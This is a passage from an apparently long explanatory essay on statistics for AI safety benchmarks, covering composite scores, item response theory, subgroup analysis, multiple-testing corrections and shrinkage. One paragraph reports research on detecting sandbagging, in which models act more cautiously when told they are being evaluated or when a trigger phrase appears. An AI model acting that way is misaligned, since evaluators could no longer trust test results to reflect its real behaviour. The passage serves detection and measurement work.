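chance that the worst of n prompts has p above t = 1 − (share of prompts with p at or below t)ⁿ.

They estimated the share from 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests, and the formula predicted the results for the other 70% well. But each original request had 25 rewrites, so a random split would almost always put rewrites of the same request in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests. Forecasting results for entirely new requests would be harder.

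Jones and colleagues recommend drawing test prompts from past traffic or from a small trial release. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose requests next month will probably resemble this month's. It works less well for people looking for weaknesses, because they change their prompts based on what they find. If the prompts that make model B fail became widely known, its average failure rate would rise as those prompts made up more of the traffic, while model A's would not change.

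## Whether a combined safety score measures one trait

A combined safety score, or composite, averages the results of several benchmarks. A composite can be a fair summary for some purpose without measuring a single property of the model. Similarly, a decathlon total is a fair way to choose a winner even though running and throwing are different abilities, and the winner may not be the athlete who throws the javelin furthest.

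*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a well-known composite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, averages the scores from five benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. BBQ tests for social bias, and HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team test whether a model refuses harmful requests. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only look harmful. The composite is meant to give the public standardized results for the major models, but Kaiyom and colleagues state that it can't designate a model as safe because the tests don't cover every risk.

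Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score rather than of the score itself. The HELM Safety composite could be adequate for spotting models that need closer attention, yet a poor basis for claiming that one model refuses dangerous requests more reliably than another. That claim needs evidence that the results reflect a single trait.

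### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from psychometrics, the statistics of mental tests. In AI evaluation, it treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as an item. It assumes that every model has some amount of an unobserved property, called a latent trait and written θ. In the widely used two-parameter version,

chance that a model passes an item = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

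The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

| Model's trait, θ | Item with b = 0, a = 1 | Item with b = 0, a = 3 | Item with b = 2, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 27% |

Software estimates each model's trait level θ, and each item's discrimination a and difficulty b, from a table of passes and failures. If θ is a single number and all the discriminations are positive, a model with a higher θ is more likely to pass every item. A higher average does not imply this, because the model can still do worse on many prompts.

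The estimate of θ can also rank models differently from the average. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, explains that two equally accurate models can get different estimates if they fail on items with different discriminations. In the two-parameter version, the estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items a model passes. A model that passes only ten items, each with a discrimination of 2, therefore gets a higher estimate than one that passes only ten items, each with a discrimination of 0.5.

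### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied item response theory to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 items. They collected one response per item at temperature zero and estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that could explain the correlations between the eight estimates.

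One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (refusing harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (answering harmless requests), with the opposite sign |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

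A model's refusal strictness correlated moderately with contextual harm (0.65) but had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01).

The number of factors is uncertain. Two of the statistical criteria indicated three factors, but others indicated two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. The factors' names are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it falls under truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks of the eight graded by searching the response for set phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect the grading method.

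An equal-weighted mean of the eight benchmarks would depend heavily on which tests people happened to write. Five of the eight test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only one is designed to test truthfulness.

### Scores that cancel

Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones. The correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and the two main refusal benchmarks were between −0.77 and −0.67. An update might make a model stricter, so that it refuses 95% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but answers only 70% of harmless ones instead of 85%. The mean of the two scores would stay at 82.5%, although each score changed by 15 points.

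Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request raised the score. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard rose from −0.18 to 0.78. With 25 well-chosen items, they could reproduce the combined score's ranking of new models with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 before the reversal.

The reversed composite comes closer to measuring one trait, but that trait is strictness, and a model that refused everything would get the top score. The original mean doesn't measure a single trait, but it counts both kinds of failure against the model. A developer who wants a model that is both safe and useful would therefore be better off with the original mean, and better still with the two scores reported separately.

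### Normal scores with improbable patterns

Item response theory can also reveal an unusual pattern of passes behind a normal average. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. It then has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of passing only the easy item and a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of passing only the hard one, although both results are one pass out of two. A person-fit statistic compares the probability of a model's full pattern with the probabilities of patterns typical at its estimated θ.

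Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such a statistic to look for sandbagging, which here means behaving differently in a test to hide normal behavior. They gave models 196 items from HarmBench and told them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. At a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of the runs in which a model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a certain phrase triggered the caution.

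The check caught only 35% of the runs in which a model was cautious about everything, because such a model looks like one that really is stricter. Comparing the new θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of those runs. The models were following instructions, so a model trained to conceal its behaviour might be harder to catch.

Models with the same estimated traits can fail on different prompts. The researchers compared every pair of the 134 models and found 41 pairs that a 40-item test couldn't distinguish on any benchmark. Yet the two models in each pair had different results on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items. Some of these differences are noise. When the researchers repeated the tests on the same model, 25% of TruthfulQA results changed, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer results. If the other benchmarks are as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for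 roughly 320 of the 1,052 differences.

### HarmBench inside HELM Safety

A composite score could fail to measure a single trait even if each of its parts measures one. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested this for the refusal of harmful requests in HELM Safety, using results for 81 models. Almost every model passed almost every item in three of the four relevant datasets (SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest), where average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, varied enough to analyse item by item.

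The analysis used 398 of HarmBench's 400 items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid 20% of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and scored its predictions of the hidden ones by log-loss. Log-loss is the average of −log(probability given to the actual result), so lower is better. The last column converts it into a typical probability given to the actual result.

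| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter formula | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

Three dimensions predicted better than one in every test. Seven predicted hardly any better than three, so the results don't establish how many dimensions there are.

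The gap between 0.470 and 0.258 makes the case against a single dimension look stronger than it is. The two-parameter formula can always match the equal-discrimination version by giving every item the same value of a, yet it did much worse, even on the data used to fit it, so the 0.470 probably reflects a problem with the fitting procedure. It is fairer to compare 0.258 with the best one-dimensional result, 0.322, which Stewart and colleagues also rely on.

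Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing a dangerous request. Results on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively, with results on copyright. Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278, a gain of about one percentage point in the typical probability. Reporting copyright separately would remove much of the problem and make a single score for the other 298 items easier to defend.

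Resistance to deliberate attacks may also be a separate trait. Kaiyom and colleagues ran some models on HarmBench in its plain form and again with automatically generated text added to get around safeguards. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.913 to 0.849) but lower on the altered ones (0.625 to 0.765), so the plain scores did not predict which of the two would better withstand an attack.

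### Items that treat developers' models differently

If one trait explains all the results, two models with the same θ should have the same chance of passing an item, regardless of who built them. When they don't, psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, describes it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias, since an item can work differently for two groups without being unfair to either.

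Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and checked whether one company's models passed an item more often than the other's within each band. They set two thresholds for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 datasets in which the company made no difference. The strict threshold allows a 5% chance of one or more false flags in each set of items tested together. The looser one allows a 5% chance for each item, so about 20 of the 398 items would be flagged by chance.

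| Models matched on | Flags, strict threshold | Flags, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overall HarmBench ability | 13 | 94 |
| Ability on the same type of request | 1 | 50 |

Combining different abilities in one score could produce this pattern. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's items concern copyright. One company's models refuse 80% of copyright requests and 80% of other harmful requests, while another's refuse 50% and 90%. Both score 80% overall, so an evaluator would treat them as equally able. Every copyright item would seem to favour the first company by 30 points, and every other item would seem to favour the second by 10. Comparing only models with equal copyright ability would remove the apparent bias from the copyright items.

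Stewart and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't claim to have established it. They estimated each model's copyright ability from the same copyright items they then tested for differences. If one company's models are better at refusing all such requests, their ability estimates will include that advantage, and comparing models with equal estimates will hide a real difference between the companies. Models from one company also share training methods, so 21 of them provide less evidence than 21 independent models would. The 50 flags at the looser threshold are another reason for caution, because only 20 were expected by chance.

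Closed models passed 77.6% of HarmBench items and open models passed 50.7%, yet the test flagged no items at the strict threshold when comparing the two groups. Matching the models on ability had already accounted for the difference, so the test doesn't measure which group is safer overall.

### The case for a single ranking

Several results support using a single score, at least for one kind of behaviour. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. The strongest pattern in the correlations between results was 7.37 times as strong as the next, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat safety as one dimension. On XSafety, another set of requests, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

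This is compatible with the three factors in the larger study, because both datasets in the language study mainly test whether models refuse harmful requests. Refusals of different kinds of harmful requests may well correlate, while truthfulness and willingness to answer harmless questions do not. Zhang, Patel and colleagues also collected ten responses to each prompt. In their simulation of a single trait, the main pattern explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. A low figure based on single responses can therefore result from random variation. This is less of a concern for the 47% across eight benchmarks, because each estimate of θ uses at least 200 items.

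A small number of items can often reproduce a benchmark's full ranking. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive test, which chooses each new item based on the model's previous answers. They looked for how many items the test needed for its ranking of ten new models to reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the full ranking.

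| Benchmark | Items needed | Items in full |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 5,694 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 400 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 100 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 1,000 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 1,273 |

The method failed on SafetyBench, where it hadn't reached 0.9 after 3,000 items, although about 556 random items were enough. On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones. The rankings by θ and by ordinary pass rate had correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks, so the plain average loses very little when ranking models on one benchmark.

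A short test does need fewer items, but that doesn't show that a benchmark measures one trait. A short test can reproduce a mixture of traits if it samples each of them, and 25 items reproduced even the self-cancelling mean of refusal and over-refusal fairly well. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that safety may not be a single trait. A correlation of 0.9 also allows errors that matter to a buyer. If one model in a ranking of ten falls three places and the others keep their order, the correlation is still 0.93.

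Short tests are also poor at finding unusual failures, because they tend to include items that separate many models. When Spagliardi and colleagues built their fixed tests, they dropped items on which nearly all models gave the same result. If an item asked for instructions for a weapon and only one model gave them, that item would be nearly useless for ranking the models but very important for deciding whether to release the one that answered.

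The evidence for one broad dimension is stronger on capability benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks, and one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one component accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models, though both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single capability number predicts benchmark scores well, even though it can't fully describe a model. A buyer who wants a generally capable model can reasonably start from one ranking.

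Zhu also found that three factors predicted the scores on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with linear methods. So the separate scores contain some useful information that even a dominant general factor does not capture.

Scores on safety tests for AI agents correlate much less. Wang and colleagues gave 18 models three such benchmarks and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between them, too low to support even one common factor. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge, in which models review records of agents' actions, it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records. Its AgentHarm score may not reflect caution, since an agent that tries to do harm but fails through incompetence also scores well.

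### How the pool of models limits the results

Factor analysis describes how the models in a pool differ from each other. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, but these studies had 134, 81, 61 and 18 models. The 61 were configurations of only 16 base models from five families, most of them run at several temperature settings. Gringras's reliability estimate for a combined score was based on only five models.

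Small pools of models can produce strong correlations by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognize harmless records on R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

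Estimates for single items are even less stable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. Difficulty and discrimination also depend on the models tested as much as on the item, so a prompt that separates today's models may be easy for all of next year's.

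The choice of models can create a general factor as well. If a pool contains both old and new models, the new ones will probably do better on most tests, so the tests will correlate. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main capability factor, and adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points.

Developers' priorities could have a similar effect on safety scores. A company that invests heavily in safety may train its models separately to refuse dangerous requests, avoid stereotypes and admit uncertainty. Scores for these behaviours would then correlate across companies even if the behaviours shared no mechanism inside any model, and inferring a shared mechanism from that correlation would again be the ecological fallacy. Zhang, Patel and colleagues infer from their factor analysis that models refuse different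 kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. They also cite studies of models' internal workings, which are better evidence because correlations between models can't establish a mechanism within one.

Truong and Koyejo point out in *AI Measurement Science* that very different causal structures can produce the same responses. For example, behaviours might influence each other directly rather than share a latent trait as a common cause. Testing more AI models would give more precise estimates of the correlations but wouldn't settle which structure is correct.

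Evaluators can at least check how much a result depends on any one developer. Wang and colleagues recalculated their near-zero correlation eight times, leaving out a different developer each time, and got values from −0.22 to +0.39.

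## Choosing subgroups and estimating their scores

If a combined score mixes several traits, an evaluator can instead report a separate score for each kind of prompt. But these scores depend on how the evaluator groups the prompts, and small groups contain too few prompts for reliable estimates.

### Where to draw the lines

Geographers call the first difficulty the modifiable areal unit problem. Statistics calculated from areas, such as counties, change when someone redraws the boundaries. C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl described the problem in 1934, and Stan Openshaw wrote a detailed account in 1984.

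Part of the problem is the scale effect, in which results change when small areas are merged into larger ones. Correlations usually grow, as Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy did when he went from states to the larger census divisions. Another part is the zoning effect, in which results change when the boundaries are redrawn, even if the number of areas stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 2% of harmful requests in Hindi and Tamil and on 10% in Odia and Kannada, with equally many requests in each language. Pairing Hindi with Tamil and Odia with Kannada gives failure rates of 2% and 10%, but pairing Hindi with Odia and Tamil with Kannada gives 6% for both groups.

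| Grouping | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| By language family | Hindi and Odia: 6% | Tamil and Kannada: 6% |
| By amount of training text | Hindi and Tamil: 2% | Odia and Kannada: 10% |

All four averages are correct, but only the second grouping shows that the failure rate differs fivefold between languages.

Topics and harm categories are even easier to redraw than areas. A request for an article claiming that vaccines contain microchips could count as health misinformation or as a conspiracy theory. A prompt can also be grouped by its language, topic or type of request, whereas a house is in only one county. But an evaluator who keeps the result for every prompt can regroup the prompts and check whether a conclusion still holds.

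Labels that seem natural can be uninformative. NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. But the median difficulty for the models was nearly the same at all three levels that the question writers had assigned, from undergraduate to expert. Splitting the scores by those levels would have hidden most of the variation between questions.

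### Fixed, discovered and predicted groups

Groups fixed before testing are the easiest to interpret, because the evaluator can't choose them to fit the results. However, the dangerous prompts may be spread across several groups. If a model fails on questions about children's medicine doses, and the groups are "health" and "parenting", each group's average will combine those failures with results from other prompts, making the problem harder to see.

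An evaluator can also look for what the failures have in common. This can reveal a dangerous group of prompts that nobody had thought of, but the pattern may also be due to chance. Suppose model A, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, gives one response to each prompt in 20 groups of 50. There is an 85% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 4% or more, even though all the groups are equally safe. The evaluator therefore has to test any suspicious group again with new prompts of the same kind.

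Predicting scores prompt by prompt avoids the need for groups. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts are about SQL, a database language, and a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a separate SQL ranking would need at least 500,000 votes in total.

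Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes about all kinds of prompts. For any new prompt, it predicts a score for each of 130 models, and

chance that model 1 beats model 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of model 1 − score of model 2))).

They tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held back from training. The average leaderboard predicted those votes better than a coin toss, and the new method improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. A system that used the predictions to choose a model for each prompt reached first place on the site in January 2025.

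This is good evidence that the best model varies with the prompt. But the ranking for a single prompt is a prediction from votes on other prompts, so it could be badly wrong for a request with few similar examples in the training data. Votes also measure preference, and people may prefer a dangerous answer if it sounds helpful.

A subgroup score is also an average, so it can hide variation within the subgroup. A failure rate of 5% on medical prompts could come from five equally common topics, one with a rate of 21% and four with 1%. Two responses per prompt are enough to estimate the variance of p within a group. If that variance is close to zero, a finer split would reveal nothing more about the level of risk. If it is large, splitting further is worthwhile when a known feature separates the safe prompts from the dangerous ones and the new groups are large enough to measure.

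### What a small group can show

Suppose a model passes all 50 prompts in a category. If its true failure rate there is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 6%. A quick approximation for n prompts without a failure is 3/n.

| To rule out a failure rate of | Prompts needed, with no failures |
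|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A benchmark with 20 categories would therefore need almost 6,000 prompts to show that the failure rate is below 1% in each. These figures assume that the prompts are sampled randomly from each category. Extra responses to the same prompts can't replace new prompts, as the comparison of models A and B showed.

### Language as a subgroup

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each language. GPT-4o labelled 50.5% of the 60,000 responses safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous.

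For a given model and prompt, all 12 translations received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri overstate this result when they conclude that changing the language changes the judgment in nearly 90% of cases. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it about 12% of the time. The consistency scores they report for individual models are much higher, from 58% to 85%.

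The labels also overlap, because GPT-4o's instructions defined a safe response as one that is harmless "or contains an appropriate refusal" but also included a separate label for clear refusals. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from equally acceptable answers getting different labels.

Real differences between languages remain. A model's share of safe responses varied across languages with a standard deviation of up to 14 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 2 points with 500 prompts per language. Qwen 1.5 had the smallest standard deviation, 4 points, but only because fewer than 5% of its responses were safe overall, so similar scores across subgroups do not mean that a model does well in any of them.

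Most harm categories contain only 45 to 51 prompts per language. A model with no unsafe answers to 45 prompts could still have a true failure rate of 6.4%. Large differences are visible even in small groups. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali, a gap of more than five standard errors. But the fifth- to tenth-highest refusal rates among all model-language pairs range only from 24.0% to 21.6%, a difference of three prompts out of 125, so the order of those six pairs means very little.

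### Star signs and false alarms

The more groups an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that one will look unusual by chance. If 20 categories are all equally safe and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%,

provided the tests are independent.

The standard warning about subgroup analysis is ISIS-2, a medical trial published in 1988 that gave aspirin or a placebo to about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin reduced deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease by 23% over five weeks. To show how misleading subgroup analyses can be, the investigators then split the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to increase deaths by 9% among patients born under Gemini or Libra and reduce them by 28% among everyone else. Star signs could not plausibly change aspirin's effect, so this difference was presumably due to chance.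 An AI evaluator who finds that a safety fix failed for two topics out of twelve may have no better evidence of a real difference, although a prompt's topic could plausibly matter.

### Testing whether an effect differs between groups

A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that an effect exists only where it is statistically significant. Suppose an evaluator measures failure rates before and after a fix, using new prompts each time.

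| | Before | After | Fall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 400 prompts each time | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 1.9 points |
| Spanish, 100 prompts each time | 10% | 7% | 3 points | 3.9 points |
| English fall minus Spanish fall | | | 2 points | 4.4 points |

The fall is significant in English but not in Spanish. However, the interaction test in the last row, which compares the two falls directly, shows no evidence that they differ. The Spanish result is uncertain mainly because there were fewer Spanish prompts.

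Testing whether an effect differs between two groups of prompts takes much more data than testing the overall effect. If the estimate of the overall effect has variance V, the estimate for each half of the prompts has variance 2V, and the difference between the halves has variance 4V, so its standard error is twice that of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many prompts, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many. If one group contains only 10% of the prompts, the variance of the difference rises to about 11V.

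An interaction test would not have been enough in ISIS-2. The difference between the two sets of star signs was 37 points, with a standard error of about 14, which would be significant at the 1% level if it were the only comparison. But 12 signs can form 66 pairs, and the investigators chose the pair they reported because it looked bad, so a result at the 1% level isn't surprising.

### Correcting for many tests

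The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.25% instead of 5%, which lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as many real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

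A correction works only if it counts every test the evaluator ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies the Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg method to every pair of models, including pairs the user might not have reported. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its primary tests together and reports others, such as fits to single benchmarks, uncorrected but labeled as exploratory. That seems a sensible way to handle subgroups, as long as the evaluator decides which tests are primary before seeing the results.

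Corrections also make real problems harder to find. Suppose the normal failure rate is 2%, but one category of 50 prompts has a true rate of 10%. An uncorrected test at the 5% level flags the category if it has four or more failures, which has a 75% chance of happening. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, the test requires six or more failures, and the chance falls to 38%. If missing a dangerous category is worse than investigating a safe one, the evaluator can use the uncorrected test as a screen and then collect new prompts for every flagged category.

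### Prompts that are not independent

Ordinary standard errors assume that scores on different prompts are independent. But prompts that share a source, such as translations of one request or questions about one passage, tend to pass or fail together. Miller introduced clustered standard errors, which account for this, to language model evaluation. The method adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster of related prompts, then calculates the standard error from the cluster totals.

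*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a formula from survey statistics for how much the clusters matter:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The variance of the average is the ordinary formula's value multiplied by the design effect. In IndicSafe, the 6,000 prompts form 500 clusters of 12 translations. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 6.5, and the 6,000 prompts would provide as much information about a model's average as 923 independent ones.

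Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum is about 50, and comparisons that treat 11 to 20 models as clusters produce false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A claim about low-resource languages in general would have the same problem, because the clusters would be languages and IndicSafe has only 12.

Some errors don't shrink however many prompts the evaluator adds. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores from AI judges and found that each judge favoured particular models. The evaluator can average out these biases by adding judges instead of prompts. When judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, the biases almost disappeared, although the model whose answer was shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

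A judge can be similarly biased about subgroups. In IndicSafe, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators more on Hindi (0.69) than on Nepali (0.57), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Part of the difference in scores between languages could therefore come from the judge.

### Pulling noisy estimates towards the mean

A multilevel model estimates all the groups together and uses the overall average to steady the noisy ones. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the resulting movement towards the average is shrinkage. For example, suppose failure rates average 2% across a benchmark's categories, and the categories differ by an amount that makes this average worth 100 extra prompts. The estimate for each category is then

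(failures + 2) / (prompts + 100).

| Failures in the category | Raw failure rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 1.3% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 9.3% |

The large category's estimate barely moves, while the estimate for the small one with the same raw rate moves more than halfway to the average. In practice, the multilevel model estimates from the data how much weight to give the average. The more similar the categories are, the closer it moves their estimates to the average.

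*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. Luettgau and colleagues recommend Bayesian multilevel models for evaluation data with several levels, such as responses within questions within subjects. Bayesian models combine the data with a prior, an explicit assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues argue that Miller's methods need at least 20 to 30 results per group, which is a problem when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. For agent tests, where a model often passes every attempt at a task or fails every attempt, they recommend a beta-binomial version, which allows for this.

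NIST is less insistent, recommending that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are measuring, choose a suitable method, and disclose their assumptions. Its report describes generalized linear mixed models (multilevel models for outcomes such as pass or fail) as one promising approach. On GPQA-Diamond, these models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but NIST considers the intervals from simple averages valid too. This suggests that simple averages are adequate for a few large groups and that multilevel models are most useful for many small ones.

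*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses a similar structure for AI agents, grouping repeated runs by task and tasks by scenario. This separates variation between an agent's runs on the same task from differences between tasks.

Evaluators who use multilevel models still need to choose weights. In one example from *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average is 78%, because most of the questions concern reasoning. The multilevel estimate is midway between the two subjects' scores, which Luettgau and colleagues say is what one would intuitively expect. But this in effect gives the subjects equal weight, and neither figure is right for a company whose traffic is mostly coding.

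### How shrinkage can hide a dangerous group

Shrinkage assumes that the groups resemble each other. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail in cases that matter for safety, such as when the developer left a language out of safety training. Suppose a developer requires a failure rate below 5% in each of 20 categories, with 50 prompts per category, and uses the formula above.

| | Using raw rates | Using shrunken estimates |
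|---|---|---|
| Chance of any false alarm, if all 20 categories have a true rate of 2% | 80% | 1% |
| Chance of flagging a category with a true rate of 10% | 89% | 38% |

Like the Bonferroni correction, the shrunken estimate flags a category only after six failures. This nearly eliminates the false alarms, but a category with twice the permitted failure rate passes 62% of the time.

The choice of prior can make this much worse. One example in *HiBayES* uses a prior under which subjects typically differ by about 0.1 in log odds. That did little harm with hundreds or thousands of questions per subject. But if an evaluator assumed differences of that size in the benchmark above, the estimated failure rate for the category with five failures in 50 would be about 2.1%, almost exactly the overall average.

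*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) illustrates the benefit of priors with a simulation in which one model is better than another on a task with only 200 questions. An analysis without a prior couldn't detect the difference, but the paper's multilevel model could. However, its prior carried as much weight as 4,000 questions per task and assumed that the better model would get 52.5% right and the other 50%. The correct conclusion therefore came mostly from the prior, and a wrong prior would have had just as much influence.

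*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that multilevel estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. This stability is an advantage when data are scarce, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate can also be stable when the prior outweighs the data.

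Luettgau and colleagues also say that multilevel models need no correction for multiple tests. Shrinkage protects against chance extremes, as the 1% in the table shows, but only if the prior fits the groups. Their rule for equivalence is riskier, because it declares two results equivalent whenever the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A category with one failure in ten prompts has a 95% interval from about 2% to 41%, which would contain the interval of almost any well-measured category. The rule would call the two equivalent even though the evaluator knows very little about the small one. An interval for the difference between the two rates avoids this mistake, and Longjohn and colleagues recommend such intervals for comparing models.

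An evaluator can keep most of the benefit of shrinkage while publishing the raw counts beside the estimates and basing decisions on the whole range of plausible rates. The category with five failures in 50 has an estimated failure rate of 4.7%, just under the limit, but the same calculation gives almost a 40% chance that the true rate is over 5%, so the evaluator has good reason to write more prompts for that category before release. Shrinkage can also pull each group's estimate towards those of similar groups instead of the overall average, so that the estimate for Odia depends more on other languages with little training text than on Hindi.

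## When results must be reported by subgroup

Breaking results down takes more prompts and produces more false alarms, so evaluators need to know when it is worthwhile. They can borrow a standard from medicine. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, call variation in a treatment's effect clinically important if it could change which treatment is right for some patients. Similarly, evaluators should report subgroup results whenever they could change a decision based on the score. This is likely under any of five conditions.

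### The claim concerns a group or a single user

An overall failure rate puts only loose limits on the rate in any one group. If the overall rate is m and the group makes up a share s of the prompts, the group's rate can't exceed m/s, because the group can't have more failures than the whole benchmark. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis proposed limits of this kind in 1953 as a partial answer to Robinson's problem.

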